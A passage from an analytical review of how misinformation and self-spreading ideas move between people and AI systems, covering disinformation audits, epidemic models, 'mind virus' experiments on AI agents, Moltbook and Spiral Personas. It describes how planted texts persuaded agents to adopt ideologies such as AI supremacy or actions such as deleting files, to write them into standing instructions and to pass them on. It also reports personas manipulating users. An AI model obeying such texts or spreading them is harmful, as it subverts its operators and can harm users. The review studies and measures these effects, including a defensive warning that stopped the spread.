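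*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower figure. In April 2025, its researchers put each of 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, but only four of these used the site to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, though about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

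The two percentages partly measure different things. The researchers object that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, did not publish all of them, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. But their own 5% is less reliable than a sample of 416 answers would suggest, because three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of 13 questions. Two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini.

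Chatbots cited Pravda sites almost entirely when answering narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers expected successful grooming to produce such citations across all kinds of questions, so they blame data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable writing that a search turns up whatever else exists.

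However, a campaign can exploit a data void or create one. Bixonimania was an artificial void, because nobody had used the word before and every page about it was false. The audit is evidence against the stronger claim that volume alone can change a chatbot's answers on subjects that reliable sources cover well. It also came too early to show much about training, since some of the chatbots' training data may have predated most of the 2024 articles.

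Both figures apply only to people who ask about a claim the network has spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 asks about the Armenian laboratories in a given month, that 5% of answers support the false claim, and that a fifth of the people who read those answers believe it. Then a is one in a million per month, and using NewsGuard's figure instead of 5% would raise it only to about seven in a million.

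There is better evidence that propaganda can influence models through their training data when it makes up much of the text available in a language. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, including a search for state-coordinated media in open training collections, training experiments, and tests of commercial chatbots. Models were more favourable towards governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and it might arise because people who write in those languages sincerely view their governments more favourably. The training experiments are stronger evidence of cause because the researchers controlled the training data.

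TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's sites, along with others under European Union sanctions, from their language model's training data. They believe they were the first to filter training data for Russian propaganda. But blocking sites has limits. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained readers to judge 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites had published such material too. The best language model they tried scored 0.73 on a measure that combines how much propaganda a filter catches with how often its warnings are right. A filter would get that score if it caught 73% of the propaganda and 73% of its warnings were right. Smaller models tended to flag pages that merely discussed a propaganda claim.

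### A model of the whole loop

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask how much filtering it would take to stop errors from growing as people and AI systems learn from each other. They track the average error in what people believe, D, and the error in what AI systems produce, Q. Both measure distance from the truth, so D is not a count of believers. In each round,

D(t + 1) = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)αD(t) + μ(1 − κ)Q(t)]

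Q(t + 1) = gQ(t) + (1 − g)D(t)

In the first equation, people get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Errors that pass between people grow by a factor α, for example because platforms promote striking posts. Somebody filters out a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach people, and people then remove a share δ of all errors by checking or forgetting. In the second equation, developers retrain the AI on a mixture of old data, with weight g, and whatever people now believe. (Bos and Bosi write γ for this weight, which is unrelated to the recovery rate.)

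Retraining pulls Q towards D. When the two are equal, the next round multiplies D by

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)]

If this is below 1, errors die out, and if it is above 1, they keep growing, much as a disease does when R0 is above 1. The weight on old data affects how fast this happens but not which of the two happens. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives what Bos and Bosi call the policy frontier, the least filtering that prevents growth:

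κ* = 1 − [1 − α(1 − δ)(1 − μ)] / [(1 − δ)μ]

With α = 1.3, δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.3, conversation between people carries 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.3, or about 0.82, of the error into the next round. The AI can add at most 0.18 before errors start to grow. Without a filter it would add 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the filter has to remove about 33% of the AI's errors.

In this example, α(1 − δ) is 1.17, so errors would grow even if nobody used AI. Bos and Bosi concentrate on the opposite case, in which α(1 − δ) is below 1 and people without AI would eventually correct their errors. Their formula never requires filtering in that case, although they conclude that a larger AI share requires more of it. With no filter, the growth factor is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and 1 − δ. Both are below 1, so the growth factor is too, whatever the AI share.

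The mistake is easy to make because κ* does rise with μ in that case, as Bos and Bosi prove, but it never exceeds zero. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, κ* rises from −37% at an AI share of 30% to −12% at a share of 90%, and a negative κ* means that no filter is necessary. Filtering is necessary only when α(1 − δ) is above 1, and then a larger AI share reduces the amount required.

| AI share of information | Filtering needed when α = 1.3 and δ = 0.1 |
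|---|---|
| 10% | Even a perfect filter is not enough |
| 20% | 64% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 70% | None |

The required filtering falls as the AI share rises because only errors that pass between people grow by the factor α. In this model, AI repeats society's errors without amplifying them, so errors grow more slowly when people consult it instead of each other. That assumption is questionable, since platforms can promote an AI's false claim as easily as a person's. If α applied to both, the required filtering in the example would still fall, from 48% at an AI share of 30% to 29% at 50%, because the same filter would cover more of what people hear.

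Bos and Bosi's recommendation to filter more as AI use grows could still be right, because filtering could lower the level of error even though there is no danger of runaway growth. In their model, the AI learns errors from people but adds none of its own once retraining begins. Suppose instead that fresh mistakes keep the AI's error above society's by a fixed amount, x. With α = 1, δ = 0.1 and no filter, society's error no longer vanishes but settles at 2.7x when the AI share is 30% and 4.5x when it is 50%. Filtering out half of the AI's errors at the 30% share would cut society's error to about 0.6x.

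A larger AI share might also make people less careful. In Bos and Bosi's extension of the model, people choose how much to check, and they check less when AI is more common or more often wrong. That lowers δ, which could push α(1 − δ) above 1 and make filtering necessary after all. Bos and Bosi also find that in divided societies, where people mostly listen to others like themselves, the long-run frontier is the same but errors take longer to fade. Keeping errors below a given level for the next few years may therefore require a stronger filter.

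Bos and Bosi did not estimate any of these quantities from data, and α is the hardest to guess. Most online posts hardly spread beyond their first audience, which suggests that α(1 − δ) is usually below 1. The equations are also an approximation that holds only when beliefs are close to the truth, so they can show when errors begin to grow but not how large they become.

Retraining in the model also depends on D, the average error in what people believe, but developers train chatbots on what people write. The two can differ widely for an obscure subject. When Osmanovic Thunström's team posted the first pages about bixonimania, almost nobody believed in the disease, so D was close to zero, yet nearly everything written about it was false. A version of the model for a single belief would need to replace D in the second equation with the share of text on the subject that supports the belief.

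## Experiments on ideas spreading among AI agents

Researchers have to guess many of these quantities for people, but they can measure them among AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, files and messages. They can start a hundred copies of the same agent, give half of them a particular message, read everything each copy writes, and repeat the experiment. They also choose which agents interact, so they don't mistake the tendency of similar people to become friends for the spread of a belief.

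*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments of this kind. The researchers call an idea a mind virus if it leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. They tested texts they had selected for spreading well, so their results show what such ideas can do, not how the average idea behaves.

### A team and a chain

In the first setting, six agents worked as a team on a programming project. The researchers gave one of them an ideology to spread and allowed it only to send messages. There were four kinds of ideology: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. After 30 turns, the other five agents were told that everything except their private memory files would be erased, and they had one last chance to write in those files. A language model scored each file from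 0 to 3. Only a 3, for notes that clearly advocated the ideology, counted as infection.

This strict threshold requires the agent to take notes. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored low on AI welfare mainly because it seldom took notes.

Agents often adopted the ideologies when the first agent could message everyone. When it could message only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest, the ideologies usually spread no further than that teammate. Much of the spread in the first case therefore came directly from the first agent.

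The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents met for ten turns each, and the researchers then erased the conversation, so an idea could survive only in an agent's files. An agent counted as infected if its files reflected the idea and were likely to make it spread the idea at its next meeting. It then met a new agent, and so on. If a meeting infects the new agent with probability p, and each infected agent meets m others, then

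R = m p

In the main tests, the idea being spread was to carry out an action, ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting files. The outcome depended heavily on where the agent had stored the idea. Some agents saved it in their standing instructions, which they see at the start of every session, and others saved it in ordinary files, which they have to open.

| Spreader | New agent infected | Failed because of the spreader | Failed because of the new agent |
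|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, idea in standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, idea in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the later agents had the idea in their standing instructions, so the chance of transmission per meeting, p, averaged about 0.5. At that rate, an idea would spread if each infected agent met more than two others. Agents with the idea in an ordinary file would each have to meet about six, mostly because they often never brought the idea up. Persuasion experiments with people almost never measure whether someone brings an idea up, but failing to do so accounted for about half of all failures here, even among agents that could see the idea.

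Infection rates dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. The rates at later hops are less certain than they look, because they come only from chains that survived, and all the agents at the fifth hop may trace back to one or two at the first. In separate simulations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured an early R of 1.3 to 2.1, which fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. It also found that 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions.

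### Spread without the original belief

Papadopoulos and colleagues also sent ideologies down chains of ten hops, scoring spread and belief separately. To measure belief, they asked infected agents questions that would bring out the ideology, such as a request for help in an argument about China, and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

Some ideologies lasted all ten hops nearly intact, while others faded even though the infection rate stayed as high as before. A message about American dominance ended up as a note about the type of computer the agents were running on. In a message about the rights of AI systems, the rights dropped out, but the custom of treating the next agent as a real mind remained. Agents had restated the messages in their own words, as in the telephone-game experiments, and blended them with their default instructions to be helpful.

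A habit of passing something on can therefore have a different R from the belief it started with. Suppose each infected agent infects two others, but only 40% of those still hold the original belief. The number of newly infected agents doubles at every step, but R for the belief is 0.8 (2 × 0.4), so the belief dies out. A researcher who only counted messages would miss this decline, which questioning the agents would reveal.

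Changes to the text can also help it spread. The researchers ran the four action ideas for 20 hops, deleting all other files between meetings so that an agent could inherit only the text in the standing instructions. Two of the texts gradually accumulated changes, while most of the surviving copies of the other two were identical to the original at the end. When they tested the altered versions on fresh agents, some infected more of them than the original had. Raymond Douglas's argument about Spiral Personas requires this kind of selection, and the experiment shows that it can happen among agents within 20 hops, at least when nothing else competes for space in their files.

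Many of the texts also resembled the Spiral Personas in style, with talk of resonance, consciousness and persistence. But these themes were about as common before any selection as after it, so selection for spreading is unlikely to have produced them. Models seem to associate this style with ideas that spread, which is another reason not to treat a shared style as evidence of copying.

### Models, tasks and a warning

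In the programming team, the ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideologies spread more widely. In the chain, however, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action ideas as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sonnet 4.6 was immune there too, and even the agent that the researchers had infected refused to cooperate, removed the text and warned its partner.

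Susceptibility therefore depends on the combination of model, idea and setting, as it may for chatbot users. The researchers selected the texts mostly by testing them on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so some other models may look more resistant than they are. All these models now have successors, which nobody has tested in the same way.

An epidemic model of agents also has to account for the possibility that thousands of them run the same language model. Outbreaks are larger when everyone is equally susceptible, and identical agents are nearly so. If half the agents ran Sonnet 4.6 instead, half of all meetings would fail to spread the idea, and the reproduction number R would halve.

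Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to infect. A strong character did not protect an agent by itself. For example, an agent that talked like a pirate adopted an action idea in pirate language. Programming tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on their work and didn't mention the idea. Agents were also more cautious when the researchers described the meeting as part of a social network.

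The researchers had the most success when they added a short paragraph to agents' standing instructions, warning them that such ideas exist and telling them not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. In the main tests, this stopped the action ideas completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 other texts on warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first agent. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the infected agent to delete the idea. In these cases, the infected agent recovered through contact with another agent, as in Daley and Kendall's rumour model.

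The warning works so well partly because the texts are easy to recognise. Each had to include an explicit request to be passed on, because otherwise agents stopped mentioning it. The claim that a router ruins sleep contains no such request. People who repeat it do so because they think it is true or useful, so a warning about such requests would not help anyone identify it.

### How many peers it takes

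Each meeting in the chain involved a single spreader. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured what happens when several peers endorse a claim. They told an agent that someone had predicted a certain temperature in Boston for the next day and that some number of its ten peers, from none to all, had accepted the claim. The agent had to adopt or decline the claim in one word. The researchers calculated the chance of adoption from the probabilities that the model gave to the two words, rather than by collecting many answers. If it gave 30% to adopting and 10% to declining, the chance of adoption was 30/40, or 75%.

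The chance of adoption followed an S-curve as the number of endorsers increased. It stayed low for the first few endorsers, rose steeply and then levelled off, as in complex contagion among people. The researchers summarised each curve by its threshold, the number of endorsers at which adoption becomes more likely than not. For a plausible temperature, the threshold was three if the endorsers were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. Agents that the researchers had described as credulous needed only one endorser, and those described as hardened sceptics never adopted the claim.

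However, the standard instructions already told the agent that it tends to accept a claim when enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. The S-curve therefore partly measures how the model interprets "enough". Without that instruction, the curve might have a different shape, which would also change the results for whole populations.

Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that plausibility, source and disposition all act through one quantity, which they call coherence with what the agent already believes. In a statistical analysis of 27 combinations of these factors, a single component explained 98% of the variation. But the analysis would produce a single component whenever each factor adds a fixed number of peers to the threshold, even if the factors had nothing else in common. The experiments that changed an agent's prior beliefs are better evidence for the argument. For example,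 an agent that expected a heatwave or a cold snap needed many more endorsers before it accepted a forecast of 22°C.

The researchers then connected 30 agents in a network and started some of them with the belief. At each step, every undecided agent learned what share of its neighbours believed the claim and decided again. On average, the belief reached 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random networks with the same number of links.

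| Model and claim | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

The difference is in the same direction as in Centola's experiment on people, but the simulation adds little independent support, because an S-curve with a high enough threshold tends to produce this difference by itself. The researchers also compared the networks using claims of borderline plausibility, for which the outcome was most uncertain. A very plausible claim would take over in both kinds of network, and an absurd one would take over in neither.

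In a further simulation, agents could drop the belief as well as adopt it. The researchers gradually added permanent believers until nearly all agents agreed, then gradually removed them. The consensus remained even after all the permanent believers were gone. The effect was largest for the least plausible claims, which needed the most permanent believers to establish but then persisted as firmly as more plausible ones.

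An SIR model cannot produce this result, because its believers recover at a constant rate whatever their neighbours think. In the simulation, agents began to doubt only if they had neighbours who doubted, and once every agent agreed, there were no doubters left. The agents also had no other source of information. The simulation never reached the next day, so no agent found out the actual temperature in Boston. In the political persuasion experiments, where people did have other sources, most of the effect faded.

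Both models are small and date from 2024, and the researchers chose claims whose answers the models could not look up or recall. An agent asked about routers could use what it learned in training, so its peers' opinions might influence it much less.

An agent's stated beliefs can also change for no obvious reason. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their position on a controversial subject, tried to persuade them of the opposite, and asked again, once immediately and once after eight unrelated exchanges. GPT-4.1 nano's position changed lastingly in 69% of trials with an appeal to authority and in 52% with no persuasive tactic, so the tactic accounted for at most about 18 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, lasting changes were more common without a tactic (87%) than with any of the five tactics tested. Counting every change as adoption would therefore greatly overestimate β,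 and for the Llama model it could not show that persuasion had worked at all.

### Moltbook

Agents outside the laboratory see many messages competing for their attention. To study this, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small social network and had six agents fill it with posts and comments. They then posted texts designed to spread and let new agents browse. Some posts infected a reader, but the reader's own posts mixed the idea with other content from the site, and none of these infected anyone else. The only partial success was a program that altered the next agent's files directly, as an ordinary computer virus does. The agent had to be persuaded only to run it.

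They modelled their network on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 and admits only AI agents. Within days its agents seemed to have discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and called for the end of humanity, and news organisations around the world reported on it. Moltbook therefore seemed the most likely place to find ideas spreading from agent to agent.

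Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 Moltbook posts, after setting aside a large spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 that tried to get other agents to spread something. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in step with one another wrote most of the messages. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven did, as one would expect of shared-source spread. The crustacean religion was the one exception. Other accounts continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, although their human owners may have caused this. The search relied on phrases such as requests to repost, so it could have missed ideas that spread without such requests.

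In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate from the timing of posts how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents acting without human direction. The software that runs most of the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, then classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were ambiguous.

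The first figure is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule may sometimes have nothing to post. If it posts at random on a fraction q of its wakings, the ratio is √(1 − q), so an agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous. An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wakings. Li also had no accounts whose true status was known, and 82% of authors had posted too little to classify.

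Li's main check used a shutdown of about two days, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, and Li concludes that agents under human control came back first. Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9% before the shutdown to 48% in the days after it, but explains this by saying that automated agents resumed before their owners did, which contradicts the first explanation.

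None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify the first author of only four themes, and there is about an even chance that four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones. All six themes became less common after the shutdown, with posts hostile to humans falling from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, but the themes might have declined anyway.

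Other findings depend less on the classification. According to security researchers whom Li cites, about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li analysed in detail, nearly all on one day, but Li had collected only about one in nine of the site's comments. Phrases about "my human" appeared in 17% of posts before the shutdown, and the site's instructions to agents had suggested the wording. An epidemiologist who counted those posts would see the phrase spreading rapidly, even though the agents had all read it in the same file.

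Conversations were also too short for much to spread through them. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment. Li reports that a post's traits fade within two replies and calls this a forgetting mechanism, but the trait is word count. Posts by human-influenced accounts averaged 119 words and replies two steps down averaged 16, which may mean only that replies are shorter than posts.

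### Agents as stand-ins for people

Some social scientists use language models in place of human participants because simulations cost little and spreading false beliefs in them harms nobody. Such simulations could provide the missing estimate of R for beliefs that people get from chatbots, provided the models' responses to persuasion match people's.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could simulate changes in individual people's opinions. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each subject, and asked again. Six language models then played each participant. The models received the person's age, education, personality scores, original opinion and other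 details, and read the same comments.

When given people's real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no clear bias in either direction, but all six were wrong about individuals by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting opinions from personal details, all six put too few people at the extremes for both starting and final opinions. Leaving out the personal details made no consistent difference, so starting opinions were far more useful than personal details.

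The models also changed their stated opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. This could make an epidemic model overestimate or underestimate how many people adopt a belief, depending on how large a change counts as adoption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 simulated people move by one point, while 20 of 100 real people move by two. If adoption requires a move of at least one point, the simulation produces 60 adopters instead of 20, but if it requires two, the simulation produces none.

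The models also could not predict which comments a person would find convincing. Their rankings had almost no correlation with those of the people they were playing. People disagreed with one another about the comments, so even a human stand-in might have done badly, but the models tended to favour the same comments whichever person they were playing. A simulation of this kind would therefore underestimate how much people differ in what persuades them, and so exaggerate how consistently one argument outperforms another.

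Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which errors could grow over many rounds because each round starts from the opinions the last one produced. If each round moved opinions 10% closer to neutral than real people's opinions would move, about a third of the original spread would be left after ten rounds. They tested only one round, so the size of the drift is unknown, but starting with real opinions would not prevent it.

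The experiments on mind viruses do not have this problem, because their agents were not playing people. Their infection rates describe agents, and there is no reason to expect the same rates among friends who talk about routers. Their design is easier to apply to people, since a study of people could also record separately whether a believer mentions the belief, whether the listener accepts it, and whether the belief has changed by then.

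## Whether harmful ideas spread better or worse

Among AI agents, the ideology of AI supremacy spread to fewer models than the harmless ideologies did, so being harmful can hold an idea back. Harm can also help an idea spread. A persona that persuades its user to leave work and preach full time does more damage than one that chats about poetry, and it probably reaches more people. Biologists face the same question about diseases, and most of them start from a model in which harm both helps and hinders the pathogen.

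### The trade-off hypothesis

Natural selection favours whichever variant of a pathogen infects the most new hosts, whether or not it is mild. Roy Anderson and Robert May pointed this out around 1980. Biologists had once expected diseases to become harmless over time, because a pathogen that kills its host also ends its own spread. *Death is overrated* explains that if more harmful variants also spread faster while the host is alive, variants that do an intermediate amount of harm can spread best. This idea is called the trade-off hypothesis. Many of the models measure harm to the host, or virulence, as extra deaths.

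Let v be the rate at which harm takes hosts out of circulation, and g the rate at which they stop spreading the infection for all other reasons, such as recovery. The average host then spreads it for a time 1/(g + v), and

R(v) = β(v)/(g + v)

If harm did not affect transmission, β would be constant and R would be highest at v = 0, as biologists used to assume. If β rose in proportion to v, R would keep rising with v, however high v was. For R to peak at an intermediate level of harm, β must rise with v at a diminishing rate. Suppose β = c√v, so that four times the harm only doubles the transmission rate. Setting the slope of R to zero gives g + v = 2v, so R peaks at v = g, where harm removes hosts at the same rate as all other causes combined.

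As an invented example, suppose users who come to no harm promote a persona for four months on average, so g is 0.25 per month, and let c = 2. At v = 0.25, the average user promotes it for two months and R is 2. R drops to 1.6 if v is four times as high or a quarter as high.

A user's posts can stay online after the user has dropped out, however. Suppose that a share f of the recruiting comes from text that is online from the start and loses its readers at the rate g, whatever happens to its author. Then

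R(v) = c√v [(1 − f)/(g + v) + f/g]

| v per month | Average time active | R with no lasting text | R with f = 10% | R with f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3.2 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 2 months | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 24 days | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1 week | 0.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

When f is 5%, the level of harm at which R peaks moves only from g to about 1.3g. At 10% it moves to 2g, but the peak is so shallow that R is just as high at 8g and higher beyond that. Once f exceeds one ninth, R has no peak and keeps rising with harm for as long as the square-root rule holds.

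This result depends on when the user writes the text. If users post at a steady rate while they are active, and each post recruits the same number of readers regardless of what happens to its author, then harm that shortens a user's activity also reduces the number of posts. The optimum then stays at v = g, however long the posts survive. Lasting text favours harm only if the user writes most of it before the harm takes effect.

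### How the hypothesis fares in biology

Only half of the hypothesis has good evidence. Biologists have often found that more virulent strains transmit faster. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* lists examples from malaria in mice and humans, HIV, and parasites of water fleas and monarch butterflies. In *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, strains of a house finch eye infection that caused more swelling spread faster to healthy birds.

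Researchers have done much less to test the diminishing returns that produce an intermediate optimum. According to *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, most models assume them. The classic supporting case is myxoma virus in rabbits, which Anderson and May set out to explain. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* recounts that even in this case, researchers first described a different trade-off, in which milder strains killed fewer rabbits but the rabbits also recovered sooner. Evidence that virulence raises the transmission rate came later.

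Parasites that survive outside the host are the closest match for posted text. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of such parasites and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. Applied to ideas, the trade-off's predictions therefore depend on a curve relating virulence to transmission that biologists have rarely measured and nobody has measured for ideas.

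### Ideas as parasites

Dawkins's description of religions as viruses of the mind was an early attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to culture. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis defended a narrower version in *Parasites of the Mind* (2018). They argue that cultural selection, which can give tools useful features that nobody planned, can also give ideas features that help them spread without benefiting anyone. Their main example is the European witch hunts. Courts tortured suspects into naming accomplices, so each trial supplied suspects and apparent evidence for the next. A hunt grew when suspects named, on average, more than one person whom the court then tried. The argument depends on the hunts having benefited almost nobody, so it is weaker wherever officials gained money or authority from them.

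Calling an idea a parasite requires showing that it harms the people who hold it, but it is easy to count an idea as harmful just because it seems wrong. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* counts most Spiral Personas as parasites mainly because they reinforce users' false beliefs. By that standard, atheists and religious believers could call each other's beliefs parasites. Lopez uses a stricter standard in *into the spiralverse*, a page of discussion on LessWrong, and reports using the word only where there was some tangible harm. Lopez also reports trying to write that most cases were harmless but being unable to do so honestly, and adds that most of these users seem energised and hopeful.

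One approach is to count only losses that users would recognise whatever they thought of the Spiral, such as lost sleep, savings or friends. Another is to ask people afterwards whether they have regrets. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote in March 2026, quotes a Reddit user who apologised for earlier posts and blamed ChatGPT for inducing psychosis. But only people who have left express regret, and they may have had the worst experiences.

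The mathematics is also difficult to apply to beliefs because a harmful belief may leave its holder able to spread it, whereas when virulence means death, the harm itself ends transmission. Someone who loses a job over a persona, for example, has more time to post about it. In the formula, v would then be close to zero however much the user suffered, and the trade-off would not limit the suffering. It limits only harm that stops people from spreading the belief, for instance by putting them in hospital, damaging their credibility or changing their minds.

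### Four routes

*Persona Parasitology* applies the trade-off to four ways in which Spiral Personas might spread, and Douglas expects a different level of harm from each.

Personas that spread through long private relationships should be the least harmful. They need the user to keep coming back for weeks or months, so a persona that puts its user in hospital is at a disadvantage. Douglas worries more about personas that make users as devoted as possible while leaving them just able to function, and thinks AI romantic partners may be among them. However, a relationship can last for years without spreading anything. It fits the model only if new conversations with the same user count as offspring, which is reasonable for users who carry a spore from one chat to the next. The biological counterpart would be vertical transmission, from parent to offspring. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced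 Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports that this route made a plant virus less harmful, as Douglas's reasoning requires.

Ideas promoted through public evangelism could harm the user more and still spread, because the user only has to function long enough to post seeds and start forums. According to Douglas, being visibly unwell makes a user less persuasive, but a public breakdown attracts attention.

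Douglas expects personas that spread through training data to be able to harm their users the most, since the user need only upload a manifesto. By the calculation above, that is right if the user uploads it early. In Lopez's typical case, the user does so weeks or months after the awakening, so a persona that incapacitated its user before then would add nothing to the training data of future models.

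When models pass the pattern directly to one another, selection no longer acts against harm to people. Douglas is unsure whether harm would then increase, but notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. Losing this selection pressure would not in itself favor harmful patterns, though, and a pattern that spreads among models might have no effect on people. In most of the exchanges Lopez found, people were still pasting the messages, so a user could have ended the exchange by stopping.

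A parasite that is good at one route is usually worse at others, so Douglas expected the personas to specialise.

### Douglas's predictions and their outcome

As a test, Douglas predicted that by late 2026 there would be distinct strains of persona, each suited to one route of transmission, with differences in behaviour and audience as well as style. If the personas still looked uniform, that would be evidence against strong selection. Individual personas that used several routes would count against the usefulness of the whole comparison with parasites.

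Nobody seems to have published a survey of the personas by route. The existing reports describe a single phenomenon, which is shrinking. In August 2026, TechRepublic still described the same mixture of mysticism, AI rights and appeals to spread the word that Lopez had found in 2025. Brinsa (2026) says in *A Religion With No Church*, a September blog post retelling a report in The Verge, that many of the personas' accounts drew little or no engagement and that some seemed to be writing more for future training data than for readers.

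CivAI gives the best evidence of mixed routes. In an encoded exchange that users had pasted back and forth, Lopez found a plan for spreading the pattern. The plan was to publish three short posts a day on X, a daily comment on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium. New recruits were to start by pasting a seed into several AI systems and reporting what happened. A single persona was planning to use several public channels at once rather than specialise in one. But Lopez found this exchange in 2025, before Douglas made the prediction, so it cannot show whether the personas specialised afterwards.

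The best candidate for a separate strain is Crustafarianism, a religion that AI agents seemed to found on Moltbook. Hyde (2026) describes it in *Prophet bots*. It uses images of lobsters and shells where Spiralism uses spirals, and it has its own style and population of hosts. However, nothing indicates that it descends from the Spiral Personas, and the agents' human owners may have had a large part in it. It also has a public website, so it did not stay on one route either.

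| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strains, each specialised in one route | Descriptions remain uniform, and one persona planned to use several channels | Probably wrong |
| Useful behaviours persist across models while style drifts | The behaviours appear in several companies' models, but so does the spiral | Half right |
| Personas evolve to evade countermeasures | No comparison of personas before and after a countermeasure | No score possible |
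| Cases divide into very mild and very harmful | No measure of harm across a fair sample of cases | No score possible |

I would put little weight on either of the scores.

Douglas was more confident that strains would appear if the phenomenon grew, but it shrank. The half-right score is also partly due to hindsight, because Lopez had already documented the shared behaviours in 2025. The forward-looking part of that prediction was that other styles would replace spirals and alchemical symbols, and there is little sign of this. Douglas had allowed for that outcome by suggesting that the spiral might serve a function of its own.

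The prediction about countermeasures remains open. The main countermeasure was the retirement of GPT-4o, and users who moved their personas to another company's chatbot got around it without the personas having to change. As for the split into mild and harmful cases, Douglas expected the mild ones to be people "we never hear about", so a search of public posts could not find them.

### Whether harm could have evolved

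The predictions could also have failed because the conditions for natural selection were missing. Here, those conditions include inherited differences in how harmful ideas are and a link between harm and spread.

Suppose that half of all seeds score 1 for harm and have an R of 1.2, and the other half score 3 and have an R of 0.8. After one generation, 60% of seeds descend from the milder kind. If copies inherit the harm exactly, the average falls from 2 to 1.8. If the seed accounts for only a quarter of the difference in harm, and the model and user account for the rest, the average falls only to 1.95. Inheritance is probably weak for Spiral Personas, because the same seed can produce quite different conversations with different users. It is stronger for the text itself. The experiments on mind viruses showed that selection can improve such texts among agents within 20 hops.

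Selection also takes time. A variant that starts at 1% of the population and recruits 10% more than its rivals needs about 48 generations to reach half. Douglas puts a generation at days to weeks, and 48 one-week generations would take eleven months. In Lopez's typical case, about a month passes between the awakening and the first public posts. If that is one generation, the variant would need four years. Only 20 such generations would fit between the surge of April 2025 and December 2026, so a variant would need an advantage of about 26% to grow from 1% to half in that time. If the training-data route allows two generations a year, a variant with the 10% advantage would need 24 years.

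Chance also matters in a small population. If a new variant has an R of 1.1 and the number of recruits varies at random, its line has about an 18% chance of surviving, based on the same equation used for the final size of an outbreak. Even with 10,000 cases, the top of Lopez's estimate, many variants that spread slightly better would have disappeared before selection could make them common.

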